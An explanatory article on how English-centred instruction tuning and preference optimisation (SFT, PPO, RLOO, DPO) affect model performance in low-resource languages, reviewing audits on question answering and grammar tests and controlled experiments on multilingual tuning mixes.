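# When instruction tuning and preference optimisation improve low-resource languages

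## Instruction tuning, preference optimisation and languages with little data

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text and can then answer questions, write or translate. Developers first train it on an enormous body of raw text, which yields a base model. They then tune it, on far less data, to follow instructions and give answers that people like. Researchers call this second phase post-training, and most of it happens in English. People also use the finished models in many other languages. English-centred tuning has sometimes made models better in those languages, including some with very little data, and sometimes made them worse.

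### How uneven the supply is

People speak more than 7,000 languages, but a handful of them account for most of the text online. *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (W3Techs, 2026) reports that 49.5% of websites were in English in August 2026, 6.0% in Spanish and 5.9% in German, though these figures count sites rather than words. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of developers' training text, acknowledges that its data has always leaned towards English. About 90% of the archive's text is in twenty languages, according to *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026). Developers seem to tilt the mix further towards English. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimated the mix of languages in several models' training data by having the models generate random text and counting the languages in it. The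 estimated share of English was much larger than its share of Common Crawl.

For the smallest languages, the kind of text available is also a problem. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a cleaned multilingual corpus covering 1,868 language-script pairs. In 70% of these pairs, more than half of the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites, mostly Bible sites. Scripture can teach a model a fair amount of grammar, but it contains little about subjects such as tax forms or fractions.

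Tuning data is even scarcer. *Multi-SFT* (Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues, 2026) describes collections of prompts with example answers as still "overwhelmingly English-centric", and adds 502,818 examples, but only in five European languages. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2024) describes high-quality data on which of two answers people prefer as "virtually non-existent in many languages".

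A low-resource language is one with little text or few training examples available to developers. The threshold varies between researchers. The classic scheme, from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), sorted nearly 2,500 languages into six classes by their number of labelled datasets and Wikipedia pages. Class 0, with almost no data, held 88% of the languages and about a billion speakers. Class 5 held seven languages, including English, Spanish and Japanese. Zulu, Lao and Irish were in class 2.

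Zamir and colleagues argue that this scheme predates the era of large models, and they instead classify languages by their word counts in FineWeb2. In their tiers, a low-resource language has between 5 million and 2 billion words, and anything below that is "extreme-low". The number of speakers is a poor guide to a language's tier. Saraiki has millions of speakers but lacks the strong web presence of Icelandic. Translation researchers often count only the sentences that have a translation. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) acknowledges that the definition is "somewhat arbitrary", since someone may create new data at any time.

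These choices change which languages a finding covers. *MLAIRE* (2026) treats Joshi and colleagues' classes 0 to 2 as low-resource, class 3 as medium and classes 4 and 5 as high, so Dutch, Hungarian, Korean and Vietnamese, all in class 4, count as high-resource. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (2025) puts all four in the middle group and reserves "low" for languages such as Chichewa and Guarani. A claim that a method "helps low-resource languages" therefore means little without a list of the languages it covers.

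### From base model to assistant

A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), teaches the model to answer. Developers collect prompts paired with good answers and train the model to make each answer more probable, word by word, given its prompt.

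Preference optimisation usually comes next. It uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer labelled. In the older method, developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a separate network that scores answers as a stand-in for human preference. They then have the language model write answers and adjust it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The training objective also includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. Reward scores are accurate only for text resembling the reward model's training data, and without the penalty the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

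Two algorithms for this adjustment appear repeatedly in the multilingual work. One, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), treats each token (a word or piece of a word) as a separate decision. Another network, the critic, estimates the expected reward at each point, and PPO makes a token more likely if the outcome is better than the estimate. PPO also limits how much a single update can change the probabilities. It needs up to four models in memory at once: the one being trained, a frozen copy of the starting model, the critic and the reward model.

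REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) drops the critic and treats the whole answer as one decision. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's score counts relative to the average of the others. If three answers score 7, 4 and 1, the best beats the average of its rivals by 4.5 and becomes more likely, the worst falls short by 4.5 and becomes less likely, and the middle one contributes nothing. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue that PPO's precautions suit models that start from scratch, whereas a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible continuations. In their runs PPO's cap came into play less than 5% of the time, and RLOO beat PPO on every dataset and model they tried. (GRPO, common in training on maths problems, is a close relative of RLOO.)

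Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, needs neither a reward model nor fresh answers during training. Rafailov and colleagues began from the same objective, reward minus a penalty for drift, and worked out what the ideal model for any given reward would look like. Turned around, that formula expresses the reward of an answer through the model's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. They also assumed, following the standard Bradley–Terry model of choice, that the chance of people preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Subtract the rewards of two answers to one prompt and the awkward prompt term cancels. What remains is a loss, a quantity for training to make small:

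$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred answer (the winner) and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser). $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of these triples, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $\mathcal{D}$. $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, assigns to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the frozen reference model, normally the instruction-tuned model from the previous stage. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\beta$ is a constant that sets the weight of the penalty on drift from the reference model, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

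At the start the two models are identical, so both fractions equal 1, their logarithms are 0, $\sigma(0)$ is one half, and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the value Dang and colleagues used, the quantity inside $\sigma$ is about 0.69, $\sigma$ gives two thirds, and the loss falls to about 0.41. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order get the largest updates. Rafailov and colleagues found that a cruder version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely, provided the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

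DPO can train on preference pairs from any source. The data is on-policy when the model being trained generated the answers. RLOO and PPO use on-policy data by design, while DPO often uses answers from other models.

Many papers use "alignment" to mean this whole post-training sequence. Multilingual research also uses the word in an unrelated sense, to mean matching a model's internal representations of sentences that mean the same thing in two languages.

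### What "better in Swahili" can mean

A higher score after tuning has at least three possible explanations, and they have different consequences for speakers of the language.

The model may have gained competence, meaning vocabulary, facts or skills in the language that it lacked before. Developers who want this usually train the model further on text prediction. Zamir and colleagues built models for Chichewa and Māori by first training further on cleaned and machine-translated text in each language, then on instructions.

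Tuning may instead make existing competence easier to draw out, which researchers call elicitation. Rafailov and colleagues describe preference learning in roughly these terms, as selecting desired behaviour from a model's "very wide *knowledge and abilities*". For example, a base model might score 30% on a Zulu multiple-choice test when it sees only the question, and 50% when five solved examples precede it. If it scores 50% without examples after instruction tuning, it has become more useful, since few people type five solved examples before asking something, but the score is no evidence that it has learned any Zulu. Comparing the tuned model with the base model given examples is a good but imperfect check, because the base model may have competence that none of the prompts tried will bring out.

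The remaining possibility is that judges simply like the answers more. Dang and colleagues used RLOO to tune Aya 23 8B, a model that had already gone through instruction tuning in 23 languages. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, preferred the new answers in 53.4% of comparisons and the old ones in 37.0%. Average accuracy barely changed on translated exam questions, from 48.2% to 48.0%, and fell on school maths from 36.6% to 35.1%, so these tests did not capture the improvement the judge saw. The gain can still be real, since clearer, more fluent replies are worth having, but part of such a gain can come from something as simple as replying in the right language, which was the first criterion in the judge's instructions.

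A win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers one model. Because judges may declare ties, a model can win less than 50% of comparisons and still win more than it loses. With DPO on English data alone, for example, the tuned Aya model won 43.3% of comparisons across the 23 languages and lost 40.6%.

Five kinds of test recur in this literature:

- **Belebele** measures reading comprehension, with multiple-choice questions about short passages in 122 language variants.
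- **TyDiQA** measures question answering, with questions that native speakers wrote in their own languages and answers to find in Wikipedia text.
- **MGSM** measures arithmetic reasoning, with school maths problems translated from English.
- **Translated MMLU** measures knowledge, with multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, originally in English.
- **Judged open-ended answers** measure perceived quality: a person or, more often, another language model compares two replies to the same request.

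None of these isolates competence. Dang and colleagues, for instance, scored MGSM by strict match, which counts a correct answer in an unexpected format as wrong. Tuning can therefore raise or lower the score by changing how often the model follows the expected format, even if its arithmetic stays the same.

### Gains and gaps

Tuning can improve a model's performance in a language without helping that language catch up with English. Suppose it raises a model's English score from 80 to 86 and its Swahili score from 40 to 44. Swahili speakers have a better model than before, but the language gap, the difference between the two scores, has grown from 40 points to 42.

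In this example, Swahili rose slightly as a fraction of the English score, from 50% to 51%, so an author who reports ratios would say the gap had narrowed. A gap can also narrow without either language improving. If English drops from 80 to 75 while Swahili stays at 40, the gap shrinks by five points. Readers cannot tell which of these happened if a study reports only the gap or only an average over languages.

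### How training in one language reaches another

A model's languages share most of its parameters, so training in one language can change performance in others. Researchers call an improvement cross-lingual transfer and a loss interference. One proposed cause of interference is gradient conflict, in which training on two languages pushes the same parameters in opposite directions. In tuning experiments, languages in the tuning data are called "seen" and the rest "unseen", though the pretraining data may well have included an "unseen" language.

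In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) measured transfer and interference between languages in pretraining. They trained a model on equal parts of two languages and checked how much text it needed in total to predict one of them as well as a single-language model did. Needing twice as much means the partner language contributed nothing, while needing less indicates transfer and needing more indicates interference. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, more often than any other language. This makes it less surprising that English tuning data could help other languages, although a pretraining result may not carry over to post-training.

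The "curse of multilinguality" is the tendency of a model of fixed size to get worse at each language as developers add more, because the languages compete for limited capacity. Longpre and colleagues found that the penalty shrinks in larger models. More data may not remove it. In one narrow task, rewriting non-standard spelling as standard, *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) reports a drop of about 40% at twelve languages even when the total training data grew with each added language, and about 52% when it did not. It is still unclear how inevitable the curse is. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space in which a model represents meanings needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of languages to keep its quality, but still finds a curse in practice, which varies with data, compute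 and evaluation method.

Post-training can also make a model lose abilities in any language, including English. Researchers call this loss an alignment tax and measure it against the model before tuning. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) report on a 3-billion-parameter multilingual model that averaged 51.6 on a set of Italian tests. Supervised fine-tuning on instruction data in seven languages, most of it machine-translated from English, lowered that average by 11.3 points. DPO on the model's own answers to the same prompts raised it by 0.6.

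## Released models compared before and after post-training

Zhang and colleagues could measure the effect of each tuning stage because they ran the tuning themselves. Researchers can also look for such effects without training a model. Many developers publish both a base model and the assistant they made from it, so anyone can download the pair and give both the same test. Two audits of this kind seem to contradict each other. One found that post-training aimed at English often improved question answering in other languages. The other found that post-training made models worse at grammar in most languages, and concluded that the harm was greatest in low-resource languages.

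### Question answering in nine languages

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared nine checkpoints (saved versions of a model at different stages of training), each with about 7 billion parameters. Two were base models, Llama 2 and Mistral. Four were chat models: Llama 2 Chat and Tülu 2 DPO, which start from Llama 2, and Starling and Zephyr, which start from Mistral. The other three were the instruction-tuned versions of Tülu, Starling and Zephyr before preference optimisation; Meta never released that version of Llama 2 Chat. These models are now old and small, so the audit matters mostly as the source of a claim and a proposed explanation for it.

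Every checkpoint was tested on Belebele and TyDiQA in Arabic, Bengali, English, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean, Russian, Swahili and Telugu. On Belebele, the model's answer was whichever of the four option letters it gave the highest probability. On TyDiQA, the model had to copy the answer out of a paragraph, and an automatic scorer checked the copied text. The TyDiQA prompts contained one solved example, while the Belebele prompts only described the format.

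Belebele scores rose significantly in most languages and never fell significantly. On TyDiQA, Tülu and Starling improved in most languages, but Zephyr fell significantly in six of the nine, and Llama 2 Chat also got worse in most. All four chat models got worse in Bengali, by 12.7% for Llama 2 Chat, 9.7% for Zephyr, 8.2% for Tülu and 0.8% for Starling. Ryan and colleagues attribute the gains in languages other than English largely to instruction tuning rather than preference optimisation.

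Elicitation may explain part of the difference between the two tests, since tuning may fix a base model's trouble with the multiple-choice format in every language at once. On TyDiQA, the solved example had already shown the base model what to do, so tuning had less to add. Tülu's Bengali results are consistent with this. The model got better at picking the right letter after a Bengali passage and worse at copying the right Bengali words, which is hard to describe as simply learning or forgetting Bengali. But this kind of elicitation cannot explain all the gains, since Tülu and Starling improved on TyDiQA as well.

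### The languages in the tuning data

To explain why Tülu gained on TyDiQA where Zephyr lost, Ryan and colleagues examined each model's training data. They ran two language-detection programs over Tülu's instruction data, one utterance at a time, and kept the cases where both agreed. Although Tülu's developers had set out to build an English assistant, about 13.1% of the data was not English, and it covered 51 languages in all. Most of the non-English text, 141,970 utterances, came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT and then shared. UltraChat, the instruction data for Zephyr, had been filtered more strictly and was 99.9% English.

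| Language | Share of Tülu | Share of UltraChat | Tülu utterances | UltraChat utterances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86.9% | 99.9% | 1,146,844 | 1,458,969 |
| Spanish | 2.5% | 0.06% | 33,091 | 876 |
| Korean | 1.8% | 0.0003% | 23,293 | 4 |
| Russian | 0.69% | 0.0009% | 9,137 | 13 |
| Indonesian | 0.29% | 0.0002% | 3,761 | 3 |
| Bengali | 0.005% | 0% | 71 | 0 |

The smallest shares in this table differ from the published ones. The paper gives Bengali's share of the Tülu data as 0.000058%, but 71 utterances out of roughly 1.32 million is about 0.005%, nearly a hundred times more. It makes a similar error with UltraChat, printing the non-English shares as fractions under a percentage heading. These errors don't affect the argument, because 0.005% is still a tiny share.

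The explanation is that a small amount of accidental multilingual data had a large effect, and it fits the broad pattern. Starling's instruction-tuned stage, OpenChat, used ShareGPT and another multilingual source in the Tülu mix, and Starling improved too. Two Chinese models that Ryan and colleagues added as a check also loosely fit. Yi, whose instruction data included a collection almost entirely in Chinese, did not improve significantly in any of the nine languages on either test and got worse at TyDiQA in a few. Qwen1.5 improved on Belebele in nearly all of them, and Ryan and colleagues think its undisclosed data was probably more multilingual.

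The evidence is weaker than it looks, though. Ryan and colleagues could count languages in the data of only two of the four chat models. OpenChat's developers never released their full dataset, and Meta has not described Llama 2 Chat's, so their language mix is a guess. The two models with counts, Tülu and Zephyr, differ in more than the languages of their instruction data. Tülu starts from Llama 2 and Zephyr from Mistral, and the content of their instruction data also differs.

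The explanation also fits whole models better than individual languages. Arabic, Finnish, Swahili and Telugu are not among the ten most common languages in the Tülu data, so each had fewer than 3,761 utterances, under 0.3% of the total. Tülu still improved on Belebele in all four, and in Bengali, which had 71 utterances. Zephyr's data was almost entirely English, yet its Belebele scores did not fall significantly in any language. If multilingual data caused the gains, it must have helped mostly in languages other than the ones it was written in, and it mattered far more for one kind of test than for the other.

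The audit lacks an ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient and keeps everything else the same. An ablation here would tune one base model twice, with and without the 13.1%. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test individual changes on models other people had trained. Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) have since run controlled experiments of this kind in *English is Not All You Need*. Across 220 tuning runs, adding even one language to English typically helped. The explanation was therefore a good guess, but the 2024 comparison could not have confirmed it.

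### A case where everyone gains and the gap widens

Ryan and colleagues also tested models on the American, Indian and Nigerian dialects of English. They used transcripts of a word-guessing game in which one player describes a secret word without using certain forbidden words. The model saw each transcript up to just before the correct guess and had to name the word.

The base models were almost equally bad at this in all three dialects, at about 5% accuracy for Llama 2 and 8% for Mistral. Instruction tuning raised Mistral's accuracy in all three. In the version that became Zephyr, it rose by 29.3 points for American speakers, 20.3 for Nigerian speakers and 15.2 for Indian speakers. In OpenChat, the gains were 36.3, 27.9 and 20.3 points. Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point before post-training to as much as 17.1 after it. The relative gap grew too, and OpenChat's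 accuracy for Indian speakers was less than two-thirds of its accuracy for American speakers, though the two had been nearly equal before post-training.

Tuning still gave Indian and Nigerian speakers a much better model, so this is not an alignment tax. It is also unclear whether tuning created the disparity. At 5% or 8% accuracy a model fails nearly every item, so any gap between groups would be small. Mistral may already have understood American players better, and tuning may only have made it good enough at the game for the difference to appear. A fairer baseline would give the base model a few solved transcripts first.

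In the same experiment, a ten-token limit on answers made Qwen1.5 appear to get worse at the game after post-training. The chat version had started to explain its guesses first and reached the limit before giving the word. With its usual chat formatting and a limit of 100 tokens, it improved like the other models. TyDiQA also scores text that the model writes, so some of the losses there could have a similar cause.

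### Grammar in 101 languages

In the more pessimistic audit, *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) tested 23 pairs of base and post-trained models from six families: Google's Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, Meta's Llama 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5, and TinyAya, a small multilingual model from Cohere Labs. Their main test, MultiBLiMP, uses pairs of sentences in which one is grammatical and the other breaks a single rule, so the models don't have to write answers.

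Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) built these pairs automatically for *MultiBLiMP 1.0*. They took real sentences from collections annotated by linguists and changed the form of one word so that subject and verb no longer agreed in number, person or gender. In English, "The points system acts as a guide" becomes "The points system act as a guide". In Turkish, however, a plural subject can take a singular verb, and usually does, so the altered sentence would still be grammatical. The researchers therefore counted how often subjects and verbs agreed in real text and dropped the patterns where a mismatch was clearly acceptable.

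A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. It does not have to follow an instruction or write anything, and random guessing would score about 50%. Chen and Jumelet used 121,305 pairs in 101 languages. They report the fullest results for the largest model in each of six families. With every language weighted equally, these six models averaged 81.85% before post-training and 78.32% after it.

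This agrees with an earlier result from Jumelet and colleagues, who ran the test on 42 models. After allowing for size and model family, they found that post-trained models scored 3.29 points lower than base models. The newer model, Gemma 4, failed on the sentence above after post-training. Its base version gave "acts" the higher probability, but its post-trained version gave "act" the higher probability. Of the 43 English pairs that this model lost, 37 had no distracting noun between subject and verb that might explain the mistake.

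MultiBLiMP covers only a narrow part of grammar, however. *BLiMPPI* (2026) has a similar test for polarity items, words such as "ever" that need a suitable context like a negation or a question. Six models averaged 66.7% on its 47 Icelandic pairs, compared with 86.4% on Icelandic agreement. It is therefore unclear how far a loss in agreement carries over to the rest of grammar.

### Measuring the loss

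A drop of three points means more in some languages than in others. If a model starts at 99%, it still knows nearly everything after losing three points. If it starts at 56%, it was barely better than a coin toss and has lost half of its advantage. Chen and Jumelet therefore divide the loss by how far the base model stood above chance, and call the result the normalised linguistic alignment tax:

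$$T = \frac{A_{\text{base}} - A_{\text{post}}}{A_{\text{base}} - 0.5}$$

Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the share of pairs the base model gets right, $A_{\text{post}}$ is the post-trained model's share, and 0.5 is the score from guessing. In English, the largest Gemma 3 went from 99.2% to 96.2%, a loss of 3.0 of its 49.2 points above chance, so the tax is about 6%. In Hebrew it went from 92.2% to 84.3%, a loss of 7.9 points out of 42.2, or about 19%. The Hebrew loss was between two and three times the English loss in points, and about three times as large as a share of the score above chance.

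Chen and Jumelet sorted languages into four tiers by how much text each has in Common Crawl. The top tier has seven languages, including English, Russian and Polish. The bottom tier has 36 languages with at most 10 million tokens each. It includes Wolof and Bhojpuri, but also Gothic, Hittite and Ancient Egyptian, which have no speakers who might use an assistant. Basque, Icelandic and Uzbek are in the second-highest tier, though other researchers often treat Basque as low-resource.

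For Gemma 3, which comes in four sizes, the tax fell with scale in every tier, but less in the lower ones:

| Common Crawl tokens per language | Tax, 1B model | Tax, 27B model | Points lost, 27B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 billion | 23.4% | 7.1% | 3.45 |
| 1 billion to 100 billion | 33.6% | 9.3% | 4.28 |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 36.9% | 16.1% | 5.40 |
| 10 million or fewer | 35.9% | 20.6% | 5.02 |

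In the bottom tier, the tax fell from 33.0% in the 4B model to 12.0% in the 12B model, then rose to 20.6% in the 27B model. Chen and Jumelet rightly attribute the rise to noise, since the 95% interval around the 12B figure runs from −10.7% to 28.1%. The 27B figure is steadier, staying between 17.2% and 20.6% as they removed the languages with the smallest test sets one by one. Its interval still overlaps with that of the tier above, so even in this family it is not certain that the tax was higher in the bottom tier.

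Differences between families were larger than those between tiers. Among the largest models in each family, the average tax ranged from 1.4% for TinyAya to 30.9% for Gemma 4 31B. Gemma 4 also lost the most in percentage points, 9.47 on average.

TinyAya's average tax of 1.4%, the lowest of any family, depends heavily on one language. MultiBLiMP has only 34 pairs in Bhojpuri. TinyAya's base model got 18 of them right (52.9%) and the post-trained model got 24 (70.6%). Because the base model was less than three points above chance, the formula turns these six extra pairs into a tax of minus 600%. Without Bhojpuri, TinyAya's average would be about 8%. In percentage points, Qwen 3.5 lost the least, at 1.02, while TinyAya lost 2.07. The 1.4% is therefore poor evidence that a model built for many languages loses less in post-training than others, though that may well be true.

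### Whether low-resource languages pay the most

Chen and Jumelet conclude that low-resource languages bear the highest cost. Their own averages for the largest model in each family show how much this depends on the yardstick. The last column below divides each tier's average loss by its average accuracy above chance, which is steadier than averaging a separate ratio for every language:

| Common Crawl tokens per language | Languages | Base | Post-trained | Points lost | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
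|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 billion | 7 | 97.85% | 94.51% | 3.34 | 7.0% |
| 1 billion to 100 billion | 38 | 93.86% | 89.94% | 3.92 | 8.9% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 83.21% | 79.00% | 4.21 | 12.7% |
| 10 million or fewer | 36 | 65.31% | 62.53% | 2.78 | 18.2% |

On average, the languages with the least text lost the fewest percentage points of accuracy. They lost the most only as a share of the little that the models had learned before post-training. Chen and Jumelet report the raw figures and defend the ratio, arguing that a score near 50% has hardly any room to fall. That is reasonable, but a reader told that post-training harms low-resource languages most will probably assume that their accuracy fell further than that of other languages.

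The near-chance scores also make the ratio unreliable. For Gemma 3, Chen and Jumelet had to leave out 12 of the 36 bottom-tier languages because the formula is meaningless when a base model scores 50% or less. In several of the remaining languages, the denominator is so small that a few sentences determine the result, as they did in Bhojpuri.

Tracking individual sentence pairs gives better support for their conclusion. The base and post-trained versions of Gemma 4 31B got the same 78.2% of pairs right and the same 4.5% wrong. Another 14.5% went from right to wrong after post-training, while 2.9% went from wrong to right. Losses outnumbered gains in all six model families, by ratios ranging from 1.4 to 1 in Qwen 3.5 to 5 to 1 in Gemma 4.

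Chen and Jumelet then examined which pairs the models got right before post-training but wrong after it. They measured the base model's margin on each pair, which is the difference between the natural logarithms of the two sentences' probabilities. The lost pairs tended to be those with smaller margins. For Gemma 4, their median margin was 5.0, meaning the base model gave the right sentence about 150 times the probability of the wrong one. The median for the pairs it kept was 8.0, or about 3,000 times. Losses were also greater for rarer forms. Among the pairs that the base model had right, Gemma 4 lost 37.4% of those that tested the dual (a special form for exactly two) and 11.7% of those that tested the third person.

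Weak margins are more common in low-resource languages, but they do not explain all of the higher losses there. Chen and Jumelet fitted a regression that compares pairs with the same margin, the same type of agreement and similar sentence structure. The odds of losing a pair were still 2.3 to 4.3 times as high in the bottom tier as in the top one, and this held in every family. If a pair in a top-tier language such as English had a 5% chance of being lost, a comparable pair in a bottom-tier language would have roughly an 11% to 18% chance.

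This result doesn't depend on dividing by a tiny number, and it is the strongest evidence that low-resource languages are more vulnerable to post-training. But it counts only losses. Where a model is partly guessing, pairs flip in both directions, so gains offset some of the losses. Gemma 4 lost 25.4% of the bottom-tier pairs that its base version had right. Since the base version averaged 68.6% there, those losses alone would lower accuracy by about 17 points, yet it fell by only 7.5. (The comparison is rough, because the first figure weights every pair equally and the others weight every language equally.) Post-training more easily disturbs what the models know of these languages, but this doesn't necessarily mean that their speakers end up with the largest loss.

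### How both audits can be right

Ryan and colleagues' audit checked whether a model found the right answer to a question, while Chen and Jumelet's checked which of two sentences it assigned a higher probability. Post-training doesn't directly reward keeping "acts" more probable than "act", especially not in a language that the tuning data barely contains. A model could easily get better at finding the answer in a Finnish passage while getting a little worse at Finnish verb endings.

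Chen and Jumelet's data come close to showing directly that post-training can help or hurt depending only on how a model is tested. They tested each model on the same sentence pairs in two ways, by comparing the sentences' probabilities and by showing the model both sentences and asking which was correct. For the 4B version of Gemma 3, accuracy on the direct question rose from 60.0% to 65.6% after post-training, while accuracy by sentence probability fell from 81.4% to 74.4%. For the 12B version, accuracy rose from 65.9% to 72.2% on the direct question and fell from 83.5% to 77.9% by sentence probability.

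Not every model shows this pattern. Across the largest models in each family, accuracy on the explicit question hardly changed, from 70.06% to 69.60%, while the 8B version of Qwen 3 fell from 70.2% to 50.7%, no better than guessing. Gemma 4 31B had the highest tax of all, losing 9.5 points in accuracy by probability. When asked outright, it lost only about 2 points, from 84.4% to 82.3%, and a user would be more likely to notice this smaller loss.

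The audits also share fewer languages than their titles suggest, and they hardly overlap on the languages with the least data. MultiBLiMP covers only five of the nine languages in the question-answering tests: Arabic, Bengali, English, Finnish and Russian. All five are in its top two tiers, and Swahili and Telugu are missing. Bengali has only 21 pairs, so the 27B version of Gemma 3 fell from 100% to 85.7% by getting three wrong.

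The grammatical loss could also be an artefact of formatting. Chen and Jumelet scored base models on plain text, but wrapped the sentences for post-trained models in a chat template, which adds markers showing whose turn it is. The comparison therefore changes both the model and the surrounding text. Jumelet and colleagues had tried several templates on Gemma 3 without any improvement, which makes a simple formatting mistake less likely. Scoring the post-trained models on plain text as well would be a cleaner test.

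Prompting in the language being tested also helps somewhat. Chen and Jumelet put a short line before each sentence, such as "Dies ist ein Satz auf Deutsch" for German, or a shorter cue where no full translation was possible. This raised the average for the largest post-trained models from 78.3% to 80.6%. It made almost no difference in top-tier languages, but in the bottom tier it added 2.1 points on average across all post-trained models. Evidently the models still had some of the grammar that seemed to be missing, and could use it once the prompt identified the language.

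The same native-language line helped the base models nearly as much, raising them from 81.9% to 84.0%, so the gap between base and post-trained models only shrank from 3.5 points to 3.4. Native-language prompts recover some competence that does not show up on the plain test, but they do not undo the loss from post-training. If anything, they make the loss look more consistent. On the plain test, four of the 23 models, all from the two Qwen families, seemed to improve with post-training. With the native-language line, all 23 were worse than their base models.

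Neither audit can isolate which part of post-training is responsible. Developers have not published the full post-training recipes or training data for any of the six families that Chen and Jumelet tested, and the families differ in their tokenisers and chat templates. The tiers are based on Common Crawl rather than on each model's training data. A family with an unusually high tax might have had mostly English tuning data, heavier tuning, or a chat template that works poorly with this test.

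A general verdict on post-training is of little use to speakers of one language, such as Basque. On the 273 Basque sentence pairs, Gemma 4 31B fell from 98.9% to 81.0% after post-training, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 95.6% both before and after. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) built Basque assistants from the same Llama model, starting from either the base version or Meta's English-centred instruction-tuned version. They note that post-training focused on English has widened the gap between languages. Even so, the instruction-tuned version was the better starting point on standard tests and in 12,890 comparisons by Basque speakers, provided the model was then trained on plain Basque text.

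## Controlled experiments on instruction tuning in several languages

Even when researchers tune the same base model several times and change only the mix of languages, the result can depend on whether they replace existing examples or add to them. Suppose a developer has 10,000 English examples and wants better answers in Swahili. She can swap 1,000 of them for Swahili examples, which keeps the total at 10,000 (replacement), or add 1,000 Swahili examples, which raises it to 11,000 (addition).

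Each design leaves the cause of a change ambiguous. If English gets worse after a replacement, the cause may be interference from Swahili or just the loss of 1,000 English examples. An improvement in every language after an addition may come from the new language or just from more training. Dhaliwal and colleagues sort earlier studies by design, and this difference explains a good part of the disagreement between those studies. Replacement studies tended to report quickly diminishing returns and some harm to English, while addition studies more often reported gains.

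*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports the same split in pretraining. When the total was fixed at 100 billion tokens, the models became worse at predicting other languages once English exceeded about 40% of the text. Adding English without reducing the text in other languages did no such harm.

### A pinch of other languages

The oldest of the tuning experiments mixed the two designs. In *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, Sutawika, Biderman and colleagues (2022) tuned two families of multilingual models, BLOOM and mT5, on a large collection of language tasks. One version of the collection was entirely in English. The other covered 46 languages and was 39% English. The models tuned on this second version are known as BLOOMZ and mT0.

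Tuning on English alone raised BLOOM's scores on sentence completion in several languages by more than half. Much of that gain probably came from drawing out abilities BLOOM already had, because the untuned model, which was given no solved examples, had scored close to chance. Tuning on the multilingual collection raised scores further, including in English. But that collection also added new kinds of tasks, such as translation and programming, which the researchers think explain the gain in English.

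In a smaller comparison that was closer to a pure replacement, they translated some of the collection's English instructions into the language of the accompanying data. BLOOMZ then scored about four points higher on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, when the instructions were in other languages, and about four points lower when they were in English.

Two later studies used strict replacement on much smaller datasets. Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, started with Google's PaLM 2 and about 4,600 English examples. They replaced 1% of the examples, about 40, with translations spread over eleven other languages. A judge model compared the resulting answers with those of a model tuned entirely in the test language. The translations clearly improved answers in the eleven languages. When the researchers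 repeated the experiment with only five of these languages, answers also improved in the six they had left out, which included Estonian and Hebrew. Answers in English got worse as the English share of the data fell further.

Even after English-only tuning, PaLM 2 replied in the language of the prompt, so these gains went beyond replying in the right language. When Shaham and colleagues divided a fixed number of examples among more and more languages, scores in unseen languages stopped rising at about four languages. However, all twelve languages were among the fifty most common in PaLM 2's pretraining data.

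Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023), in *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, tested a harder case, Llama 2, whose pretraining text was overwhelmingly English. They kept the total at 3,200 conversations and replaced 200 English ones with Spanish ones, then another 200 with Russian ones, and so on through German, Chinese and French. GPT-3.5 rated the helpfulness of the answers, and any reply in the wrong language got the lowest score. In languages such as Italian, Finnish and Bulgarian, ratings rose sharply after the first replacement and levelled off with three tuning languages in total. Scores on XNLI and on multiple-choice commonsense questions did not consistently improve.

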